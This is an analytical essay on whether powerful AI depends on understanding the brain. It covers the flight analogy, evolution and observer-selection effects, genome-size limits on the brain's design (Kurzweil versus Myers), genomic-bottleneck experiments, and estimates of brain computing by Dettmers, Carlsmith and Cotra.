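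Other cases may point the other way. Stars show that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, and physicists have heated gas well beyond the temperature of the sun's core, yet nobody has built a working fusion power station. Fusion machines may, as an optimist could reply, still fall short on the variables that matter, but the key variable is much easier to identify after an invention than before it. Living cells are a harder case for the optimist. Chipmakers can pattern silicon at nanometre scale, but nobody has used that ability to build a machine that copies itself as a bacterium does.

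Aeroplanes show that people can sometimes match an animal's ability without understanding how the animal does it, which refutes the claim that this is impossible. But we can't use this example to estimate how likely AI is to succeed without an understanding of the brain, because that depends on how often such projects succeed, and one success tells us very little about that.

### A test for any property of the brain

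Kokotajlo's argument also yields a test that does not depend on the flight data. Critics often name some property X that seems important to how brains work, point out that nobody knows how to give it to a machine, and conclude that powerful AI is far away. Kokotajlo thinks this is worthless as it stands, because there would be many such properties even if powerful AI were close. To repair the argument, the critic has to show two things:

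- X is probably necessary for powerful AI.
- Engineers will probably not find X fairly soon after they have enough computing power.

Flight gives an example of each kind of failure. A critic in 1895 could have said, correctly, that birds use energy far more efficiently than any machine, but aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency. The critic could also have said that nobody knew how to control a machine in the air. Control was necessary, but inventors worked it out soon after engines were good enough.

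The case for the biological requirement depends on similar claims about necessity and slowness, but the second condition is harder to meet than it may appear. It depends on how long engineers will take to get X by any means, which may be much less time than neuroscientists need to explain it. Engineers can have a computer search for a design, make the system larger so that a cruder design is good enough, or take a hint from biology. A property might remain unexplained in brains for another two hundred years and still fail the second condition because engineers had found their own version of it.

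Much of what Allen and Greaves wrote about the brain fails the first condition. They gave evidence that closer study reveals more variation among neurons, but no argument that a machine needs this variation to think. The LessWrong writer who doubted that software could have a coherent sense of self named a property that might matter, but he did not show that AI research requires it. Kokotajlo thinks a critic could make a better argument from data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. He sketches one that satisfies both conditions and calls it good, though he does not accept it.

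The test is limited because it puts the whole burden of proof on the critic. Before anyone has built a machine, it is hard to show that it needs a particular property, and just as hard to show that it doesn't. If a critic fails the test, we should discard the argument and return to our earlier view, which may have been that powerful AI is a long way off.

### Complicated mechanisms with simple functions

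Kokotajlo mainly discusses properties that engineers may be able to do without. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes argues that even when engineers need what a brain circuit does and nobody can explain how it works, this need not stop them.

His main example is the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion. Biologists still can't fully explain how its thirty-odd neurons work, but one line of code can produce a similar rhythm, for example by returning the sine of the elapsed time. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked in an article whether circuits of this kind are understandable, and according to the history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, the picture has only become more complicated since.

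The same history describes the cells in a frog's eye that respond to passing insects. Neuroscientists have argued for half a century over two models of how these cells detect movement, one based on studies of a weevil and the other on studies of a rabbit. In 2017 researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly, including which synapses excite and which inhibit, but this did not settle the debate. A programmer can write a basic motion detector without knowing which model is correct, by comparing each frame of a video with the last.

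Byrnes uses an experiment in electronics to explain how mechanisms get so obscure. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with only 37 logic gates. It used some of its transistors as something other than on-off switches, apparently relied on stray electrical effects between its parts, and behaved differently on nominally identical chips. A human engineer would have avoided such effects, but evolution uses whatever works. Byrnes thinks neurons offer evolution many more such opportunities, and gives the example that a dendrite acts as a spring when tugged.

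He generalizes from this that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that is useful, and then write a program that does the same. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so he thinks there must be an intelligible explanation of why the circuit helps.

His argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what a circuit is for to being able to write the program. The lobster's rhythm is an unusually favourable example, since anyone who can describe the output can produce it. Face recognition is different. Everyone knows what it is and why it is useful, but programmers tried for decades to write rules for it and had much more success once they trained neural networks on examples.

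Byrnes's claim is more convincing about how a brain learns than about what it has learned. He is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model, and chooses actions that bring reward. If he is right, a short program might capture the learning procedure, even though nobody could write down everything an adult cortex has learned. But his view is a hypothesis, and the claim is less plausible if different areas of the neocortex work in very different ways.

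He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he thinks contain the instincts. If an instinct helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, evolution would have kept it, but there would be no simple explanation of what it computes or why.

Byrnes expects the key principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. Human intelligence includes known abilities, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology, and engineers can check whether a machine has them. To understand the worm completely, a biologist would have to know the purpose of every feature of its neurons. One feature might be a side effect of something else, while another might help the worm in a situation that comes up once every five generations, and it would be very hard to tell them apart.

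A reader objected that Byrnes uses "key operating principles" to mean the algorithms in the human case but the entire causal machinery in the worm's. The objection is fair, since the worm would presumably be easier if the task were only to reproduce a few of its behaviours. Byrnes accepts this when he clarifies that explaining a particular set of behaviours is feasible but recovering the full design of a nervous system is not. The narrower claim is still useful to an engineer, because building AI is the feasible kind of task.

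Byrnes says the whole argument is an attempt to explain some of his intuitions, and he acknowledges that many people who know far more than he does disagree with his forecast. The lobster and frog examples support his distinction between mechanism and function, but they do not show that the useful functions of the human brain are simple enough for people to program within a few decades.

### Building intelligence without understanding it

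Byrnes still expects engineers to understand what a circuit does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers can succeed with even less understanding. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they offer two precedents. Natural selection produced human intelligence with no understanding involved. AI developers have made their recent progress with gradient descent, a procedure that measures a neural network's errors and adjusts each of its connections slightly to reduce them. The developers repeat this an enormous number of times and don't need to know what the finished network has learned.

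In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence must have general principles, because the same kind of brain that learned to chip stone axes went on to invent nuclear reactors. They also say that scientists know very little about the brain's cognitive algorithms. On their view, the critics may be right about the state of neuroscience and still be wrong that it holds AI back.

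The evolutionary precedent has a long history. Chalmers used a version of it to support his first premise, that AI will exist before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines how much the precedent proves and raises two difficulties.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution's trials by brute force. They put the number of insect neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁴, raise this to 10²⁵ to cover other animals, and allow a billion years for the evolution of nervous systems. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform about 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second, or FLOP/s. Cruder and more detailed neuron models give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of the time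 reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

An engineer could evolve intelligence with less computation than it would take to simulate all of natural evolution. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that they have no good way to tell which. They doubt that the savings would be large enough to make a rerun of evolution practical.

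The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Any intelligent observers would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. The fact that humans evolved therefore does not by itself show that the process was easy.

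How serious this is depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should treat your own existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers like you, which overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. A rival approach uses only the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group. If the group contains only intelligent beings, they all live where evolution succeeded in producing intelligence, so that success isn't evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and we have to rely on other evidence.

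Shulman and Bostrom find evidence in other animals about how much luck it takes to evolve intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent, and their lines split from the human one long before humans existed. Humans could have evolved even if none of these animals had become intelligent, so the animals' abilities suggest that evolution can get a long way from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. But octopus intelligence may rest on methods that would not scale up to human level, and nervous systems themselves may have been a very lucky development.

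The timing of human evolution provides further evidence about how many unlikely steps it required. A step is "hard" if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If a planet completes *n* hard steps within that period, the chance that it finished them all by a given fraction *f* of the period is roughly *f* to the power *n*. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about 80% of the way through. About 21% of successful planets would finish seven hard steps that early, but fewer than one in a billion would finish a hundred. Human evolution therefore probably did not need hundreds of hard steps, and the same model allows at most one in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. But the calculation limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty,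 so a single step could in principle have been almost impossible.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. It weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's narrower point even less, because they need only one example of a process that produced intelligence without understanding it, and evolution is an example however lucky it was. The selection effect matters when someone infers from this example that engineers will succeed soon or cheaply.

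Gradient descent is the better precedent for that further claim. This selection effect does not apply to it, because people would exist to observe the results whether or not it worked. It has also worked many times, and it produced the systems that now write most of the approved code at Anthropic. Its record does not guarantee that it will produce every ability AI research needs, but a critic who expects it to fall short now has to say which ability it will fail to produce.

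## What the size of the genome says about the brain's design

Byrnes and Kokotajlo both suspect that the useful part of the brain's design is much simpler than its tissue, but neither gives a figure. Kurzweil gave an upper limit. He reasoned that the design cannot contain more information than the genome, because every human brain grows from a fertilised egg. The genome is the complete set of DNA in that egg, and it would fit on a memory stick.

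### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Ganapati's Wired article *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* set out the calculation after Kurzweil spoke at a conference in August 2010. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to record, and the whole sequence takes 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes without losing anything. He attributed half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code, which is shorter than plenty of commercial software.

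A list of the brain's connections would take up far more space than the genome. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) assumes 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. All the synapses together take 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without recording their strengths. This is some 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome, so Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend much on his compression estimate.

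The genome must therefore encode rules for growing the wiring, not the wiring itself. Such rules can be very short. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, produces a grid of any size. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a very small animal could do without such rules. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

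The size of a genome is only an upper limit on the information in the brain's design. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than forty times as large as a human's, but its brain is presumably not forty times as sophisticated.

### The exchange with Myers

Wired's headline for the story dated the reverse-engineering of the brain to 2020. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, took the arithmetic to be a plan to derive a brain from its DNA, and called its premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools, along with regulatory switches that let cells respond to their surroundings, and that the brain forms as billions of cells interact. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. The program, in his view, is the organism's development, so anyone starting from the sequence would have to simulate all of it.

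Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's compression would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, and biologists could not have worked this out from the sequence. They learned it by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others. Myers added that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds. AI programs have since become good at this, but biologists can't work out everything a protein does in a cell from its shape alone.

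Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a program comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code, and it was "not a proposed strategy for accomplishing reverse-engineering". He expected scientists to learn how the brain works by studying brains. Ganapati's article supports this, since it quotes him saying that the real objective was to understand the brain's principle of operation. RHEB is therefore a good objection to reverse-engineering the brain from the genome, which Kurzweil had not proposed.

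In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers accepted the correction but still rejected the genome's size as a ceiling on the brain's complexity. He argued that the size of the seed of information that starts a process does not limit the complexity of the result if later interactions keep adding information. Similarly, the number of transistors in an Intel chip does not show that Microsoft Word is simple, and a perfect emulator of the chip would not include a copy of the video game *Halo: Reach*.

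The analogy is sound but limited. Programmers wrote Word and supplied the information in it. To apply the analogy to the brain, we have to ask what adds information that the genome lacks, and whether any of that information is part of the brain's design.

### What else goes into a brain

A description is short or long only relative to the language it is written in. A short program for one computer will run on another, but only with an interpreter, a second program that imitates the first computer. The genome is like a program for a very unusual computer, a living cell. A rough upper limit on the length of the shortest ordinary program that outputs a particular newborn brain is

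*G + I + E + R*

where *G* is the compressed genome, *I* describes the egg cell and the physics and chemistry that act on it, *E* is what the surroundings contribute, and *R* records the accidents of development. Kurzweil counted only *G*.

*R* may be enormous. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that random variation in gene activity and development makes brains differ in ways nobody could predict from the genome. Myers said much the same about pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. He called them as unique as snowflakes, and insisted that their differences matter and that the genome does not specify them.

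But these accidents aren't part of the brain's design. Even identical twins have differently wired brains, and both can think, so intelligence can't depend on one particular set of accidents. An engineer who needs variety among artificial neurons can use a random number generator. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a study by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that supports this. They used artificial evolution to set only the probabilities that neurons of one type connect to neurons of another, and the resulting networks could perform simple computations and control movement without training. We can therefore leave *R* out of a program for a working brain, unless we want to emulate a particular person, which would also require everything that person has learned.

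The role of the environment is harder to dismiss. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella came down closer to Myers, though he thought Myers too harsh. Kurzweil had said that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Novella answered that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself and the language areas need exposure to language. He agreed with Kurzweil that the brain repeats some modules billions of times, but did not think the copies were simply redundant, because each has its own meaningful pattern of connections to other regions.

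Novella is right about development, but engineers can supply experience too. Kurzweil himself told Wired that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Experience also can't account for everything. Zador describes related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different shapes. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups still dig like their biological parents. Spiders can hunt from birth. The genome therefore includes a good deal of information about what brains should do.

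The remaining term, *I*, stands for the cell and the laws of nature. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) discuss the old comparison of the genome to a recipe, which can leave out the chemistry of baking because the oven and the ingredients take care of it. A programmer simulating an embryo would have to put the equivalent of that chemistry into the program. Nobody has measured *I*, but it probably contains little that is specific to thinking, since the same physics and much the same cell chemistry also produce kidneys. The egg's machinery also consists largely of molecules that the genome encodes. Even a small *I* would not make the program practical to run, because simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo could take an enormous amount of computing.

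Kurzweil's claim holds if we take a cell's machinery and the laws of physics as given. A short description of a working newborn brain then exists, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a brain needs trillions of lines of design.

### Why a short description can be hard to find

A short description may be very hard to discover. Zador gives the example "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", though not as an objection. Together with the rules of Go, that sentence specifies an extraordinary player, but it is no help in building one. The number of possible 25-million-byte programs has about 60 million digits, so engineers would need something other than the program's length to guide their search.

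Reading the genome doesn't give much guidance, either. Mitchell and Cheney explain that the genome's effects on the body are indirect and spread across many genes, unlike a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the building. They compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds something like it. The numbers may have no simple relationship to anything in the image, and they are useless without the half of the network that does the rebuilding. In a growing animal, the embryo's cells do the rebuilding, and they keep changing as they do it. *Complex computation from developmental priors* still calls it a "mystery" how development turns a genome into working circuits.

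The science journalist John Horgan attacked Kurzweil's optimism in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Kurzweil had called the compressed genome "a level of complexity we can handle", and Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper levels of complexity, which had frustrated attempts to turn discoveries into treatments. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, it had brought medicine little of the promised benefit. These setbacks don't refute the ceiling that the genome's size puts on the complexity of the brain's design, because short rules can generate endless detail, but they do show that scientists can have the whole sequence and still be far from understanding what it produces.

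Novella makes a related point about speed. Kurzweil liked to cite the genome project, which began slowly and finished early as its tools improved. But the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, whereas Novella expected brain science to get harder as it advanced, an effect Allen and Greaves would later call the complexity brake. Myers's best objection, which also applies to Kurzweil's later reply to Allen, is that Kurzweil never measured how much people already knew about the brain. Myers wrote that a penny in the bank also grows exponentially but won't be a million dollars in twenty years. The size of the genome could at most suggest how much there is to learn about the brain, not how much people already know or how fast they are learning.

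### Squeezing a network through a small code

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck", and suspects that it is useful. The genome has no room to list every connection, so it has to encode general wiring rules, which may work in more situations than a full wiring diagram would.

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether a small code can specify a working network. They gave every neuron in a large artificial network a binary label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network before any further training.

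On handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and scored about 98% when fully trained. A code of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94% without further training. With a code of 613 parameters, the score was 79%, against 10% for guessing. Shuffling the connections reduced the score to chance, so the code had captured their arrangement and not just their typical strengths. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network produced with 92-fold compression scored 76%, against 89% for the fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, performance remained excellent at about 3,500-fold compression.

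These ratios are far below the roughly 600,000 that a human genome would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the minimum code grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further, but they did not test networks close to the size of a brain. Artificial networks are also so redundant that a standard technique can delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy.

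The experiments give less support to the idea that a small code speeds up learning. On the photographs, the compressed network started ahead but improved at the same rate as a randomly initialized one. A code from the digits task slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing, though a code from the photographs helped with house numbers.

In those experiments, the large network had to learn each task before it could be compressed. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained the small network directly. Their large network consisted of copies of a module with 20 to 80 neurons, and the small one, with three layers of 16 neurons, generated the links between copies. One task was to report whether the last *n* digits of a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every *n* up to 40. With ordinary training,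 each new module of 80 neurons adds 6,400 connections to learn, whereas the small network stayed almost the same size as the task got harder. For modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the links it generated also withstood random disturbance better. But some of the small networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) studies networks that are closer to biology because they grow from a compact developmental code. It reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. However, the comparison includes only 65 competent random networks and doesn't show whether other compact codes would do as well.

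These results support Kurzweil's claim that short descriptions exist, at least for small networks and simple tasks. They do little to support his timetable, because in each case the researchers already had a task they could score and a search method that worked on it. They give more support to the view that AI can do without brain science, whatever Zador himself thinks AI still needs from neuroscience. Shuvaev and Hamidi's teams borrowed one idea from genetics, that a small code can specify a large network, and found the codes by gradient descent, without having to work out how an embryo builds a network from its genes.

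## How much computing a brain does, and whether AI has to match it

The genome limits how long a description of the brain's design can be, but a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to run. Someone could accept Kurzweil's argument about the genome and still expect a long wait, because machines may not be fast enough yet to do what a brain does. On this view, engineers don't have to explain the brain, but every discovery that neurons do more computing than scientists thought pushes the expected date back.

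In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers objected that Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match the brain by about 2020 relied on the neuroscience of 2005. Dettmers estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

### How Dettmers reached 10²¹

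Simple estimates count the signals that cross synapses. In an example from Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not*, if 100 billion cells have up to 100,000 connections each, and each connection carries one signal per second, the brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. This count would miss anything the brain computes below the level of the synapse.

Dettmers wanted to include what happens inside dendrites, which older models treated as passive cables. A dendrite can produce its own electrical spike, which amplifies signals in neighbouring branches and may or may not make the whole neuron fire. Only a few teams can measure these spikes, because it requires attaching a tiny clamp to a dendrite. Dettmers dates the evidence that they matter for information processing to 2013. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, an artificial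 network that slides filters across an image to recognise what is in it.

His estimate multiplies everything together:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

- 8.6 × 10¹⁰ is the number of neurons in an adult brain.
- 200 is the number of times per second that the calculation updates each neuron.
- 10,000 is the number of synapses on a typical neuron, and the 5 beside it covers the state of each synapse at the five most recent steps.
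- 5 × 50 is the number of dendrite branches, five on each of 50 dendrites, and the last 5 again covers the five most recent steps.

Dettmers chose five steps because people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. This doesn't fit well with the rest of the formula, because five frames of video last a sixth of a second, while five steps at 200 per second last a fortieth.

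He regarded the result as a lower bound. It leaves out the proteins and genes that adjust a neuron's behaviour, electrical synapses, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and learning. He could not estimate how much computing learning takes because nobody knows how the brain does it.

Dettmers started from Tianhe-2, then the top-ranked supercomputer, which reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark that resembles practical work. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take about 21 doublings. This would happen in 2037 at roughly one doubling a year, in 2053 at one every 1.8 years, and in 2078 at one every three years, the rate at which network connections were improving. All three dates fall within this century, so his pessimism depends on two further claims, that the brain's true figure is well above 10²¹ and that AI programs run far below the benchmark speed because they move so much data between chips.

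### Byrnes's objections

In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, his 2021 reply to Dettmers, Byrnes objected to multiplying the number of neurons by 200 updates per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron. He did not dispute the figures themselves, although AI Impacts puts the number of synapses per neuron at only 2,000 to 3,000.

Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch on the same neuron, or 10,000 × 250 = 2.5 million operations. But most synapses are far from any given branch, and a distant synapse can affect that branch only by contributing to some overall effect, such as whether the synapse's own dendrite produces a spike. A program can therefore process each synapse once, total the effects for each branch, and then combine the branches. This takes about 10,000 + 250 operations, roughly 240 times fewer.

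The formula also pairs five past states of each synapse with five past states of each branch, a factor of 25. Byrnes suggests that the program instead store a few numbers describing the neuron's present condition and update them at each step, as a bank updates a balance without re-adding all the old transactions. This reduces the factor of 25 to about one.

Finally, at a typical step, most synapses have received no input for hundreds of milliseconds, so the program can skip them. Byrnes thinks this reduces the computing needed by roughly another factor of ten.

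Together these changes reduce the figure by a factor of 240 × 25 × 10 = 60,000, which Byrnes gives as about 50,000. He asks readers not to divide 10²¹ by this number and call the answer his estimate, because he was only arguing against Dettmers's calculation and had no figure of his own. In December 2025 he added a note saying that he no longer stood by many details in the opening part of his post but was more confident than ever in the part discussed here.

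His first objection seems right, even on fairly generous assumptions about what dendrites do. If every branch on a neuron directly affected every other branch, that would add 250 × 250 = 62,500 operations, and the total would still be less than a thirtieth of 2.5 million.

Byrnes says less about the processes that Dettmers left out. He points out that a full model of a transistor is also enormously complicated, but only a tiny part of that complexity contributes to what a computer calculates. He also thinks the brain's learning procedure can't be very intricate, because people can learn rocket engineering, which evolution didn't specifically prepare them for. Such a procedure can rely on little more than the assumptions that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. He presents this as an intuition, not a rigorous argument.

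A simpler reason to doubt that genes add much to the figure is that they act slowly. Dettmers says that neurons use genes to respond to demands lasting from minutes to hours. A process that slow can need few operations per second even if it is very hard to understand.

One commenter under Byrnes's post thought Dettmers's analysis would be a lot more reasonable if he replaced "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) with "whole brain emulation". A high estimate of how much computing the brain does is a bigger problem for emulation, which has to reproduce what the cells do, than for AI that engineers design from scratch.

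### Carlsmith's estimate

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) investigated how much computing would be enough to perform every task a brain performs, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts.

He gives most weight to a method that adds up the computing needed to reproduce the brain's mechanisms. Somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Another method takes a part of the nervous system whose function engineers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He trusts this less because the retina may not be typical and nobody is sure what the visual cortex, the other obvious candidate, is doing. He also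 mentions estimates based on how much information the brain moves, but had not checked them.

His remaining method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

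This ceiling is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim that the genetic and protein processes missing from his formula raise the brain's complexity by orders of magnitude. Even if each operation erases only one bit, the brain's energy supply allows only about six times his figure. As Carlsmith acknowledges, the method isn't conclusive. Physics sets no minimum energy for a step that erases nothing, and a computer might need many operations to imitate one event in a cell.

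Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that his background is in philosophy, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts he found may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes enough memory and fast enough connections to keep the processors busy, which can be a large assumption. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every step.

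In a later post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of mechanisms and adjusts it downwards. He thinks a gaming graphics card would probably be plenty for human-level AI running at human speed. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or about 12 gigabytes, once you remove the redundancy. This is nearly a million times less memory than Izhikevich needed. These estimates depend heavily on whether the goal is to copy the brain's parts or to store what it has learned.

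### One neuron as a network

A later experiment gave some support to Dettmers's comparison between a neuron and a whole network. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) took a detailed computer model of a single neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it varied inputs, and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the team removed from the model a type of receptor that helps dendrites produce spikes, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

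A single artificial unit is therefore a poor substitute for a cortical neuron, and comparing the number of units in an AI system with the number of neurons in a brain overstates the AI system's relative computing power. The experiment also suggests that dendrites account for much of the difference between a unit and a neuron, as Dettmers thought.

But it doesn't show how much computing the neuron's job requires. A general-purpose network can be a very wasteful way to imitate something. One trained to copy a pocket calculator would perform far more operations than the calculator's own chip. The networks also had to match the timing of individual pulses, and nobody knows how much of that precision matters to thought. A machine might be able to write and test programs without it.

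### A lifetime of computing

These figures are for running a brain. Training an AI system takes far more computing than using it once. For example, Carlsmith notes that the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

The nearest human equivalent of training an AI model is growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. At Dettmers's figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s, it does about 10³⁰ FLOP.

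For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the AI company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its Grok 4 model. This was the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Computing in 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough") | 10²⁴ | 500 |
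| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers's lower bound) | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

If the correct estimate is anywhere in Carlsmith's range, developers have already trained a system with more computing than a person's brain does in thirty years, but if Dettmers is right, they have used one two-thousandth of what the brain does in that time.

On the lower estimates, Grok 4's training used a human lifetime's worth of computing, yet Grok 4 could not do everything a thirty-year-old can. One explanation is that today's training methods use computing less efficiently than the brain does. Another is that a lifetime is the wrong comparison, because much of the brain's ability comes from evolution rather than from learning after birth. A critic could take the gap as a sign that AI still lacks something the brain has, but that wouldn't mean developers have to study brains to find it.

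Grok 4's training also tests Dettmers's hardware forecast. If the run lasted a hundred days, it averaged nearly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 100,000 times the speed he used for Tianhe-2. That is about 17 doublings in ten years, whereas his fastest scenario had one a year. The comparison favors the newer machines, because AI chips use less precise arithmetic than his benchmark did and much of the growth came from buying more chips. Even so, moving data between chips has held AI back much less than he expected.

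### From brain figures to dates

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, drew on his work in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, so she began by estimating it from what she called biological anchors, quantities from nature that might indicate the answer.

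One anchor was the computing a brain does in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest was all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. In between were estimates for training a neural network that needs roughly as much computing to run as a brain does. These depended on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did, since a task takes much longer to learn when feedback comes after a year than after a second. Another estimate used the size of the genome as a guide to the number of parameters.

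Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them. She then projected how fast training methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would be willing to spend. The forecast date was the year someone could afford the training run. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on the weight given to each. The estimate of the brain's speed matters less than one might expect. Raising it from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s multiplies the lifetime anchor by a hundred, but this adds less than seven years to the wait if the computing a developer can afford doubles every year. Replacing 10¹⁵ with Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ adds about twenty years.

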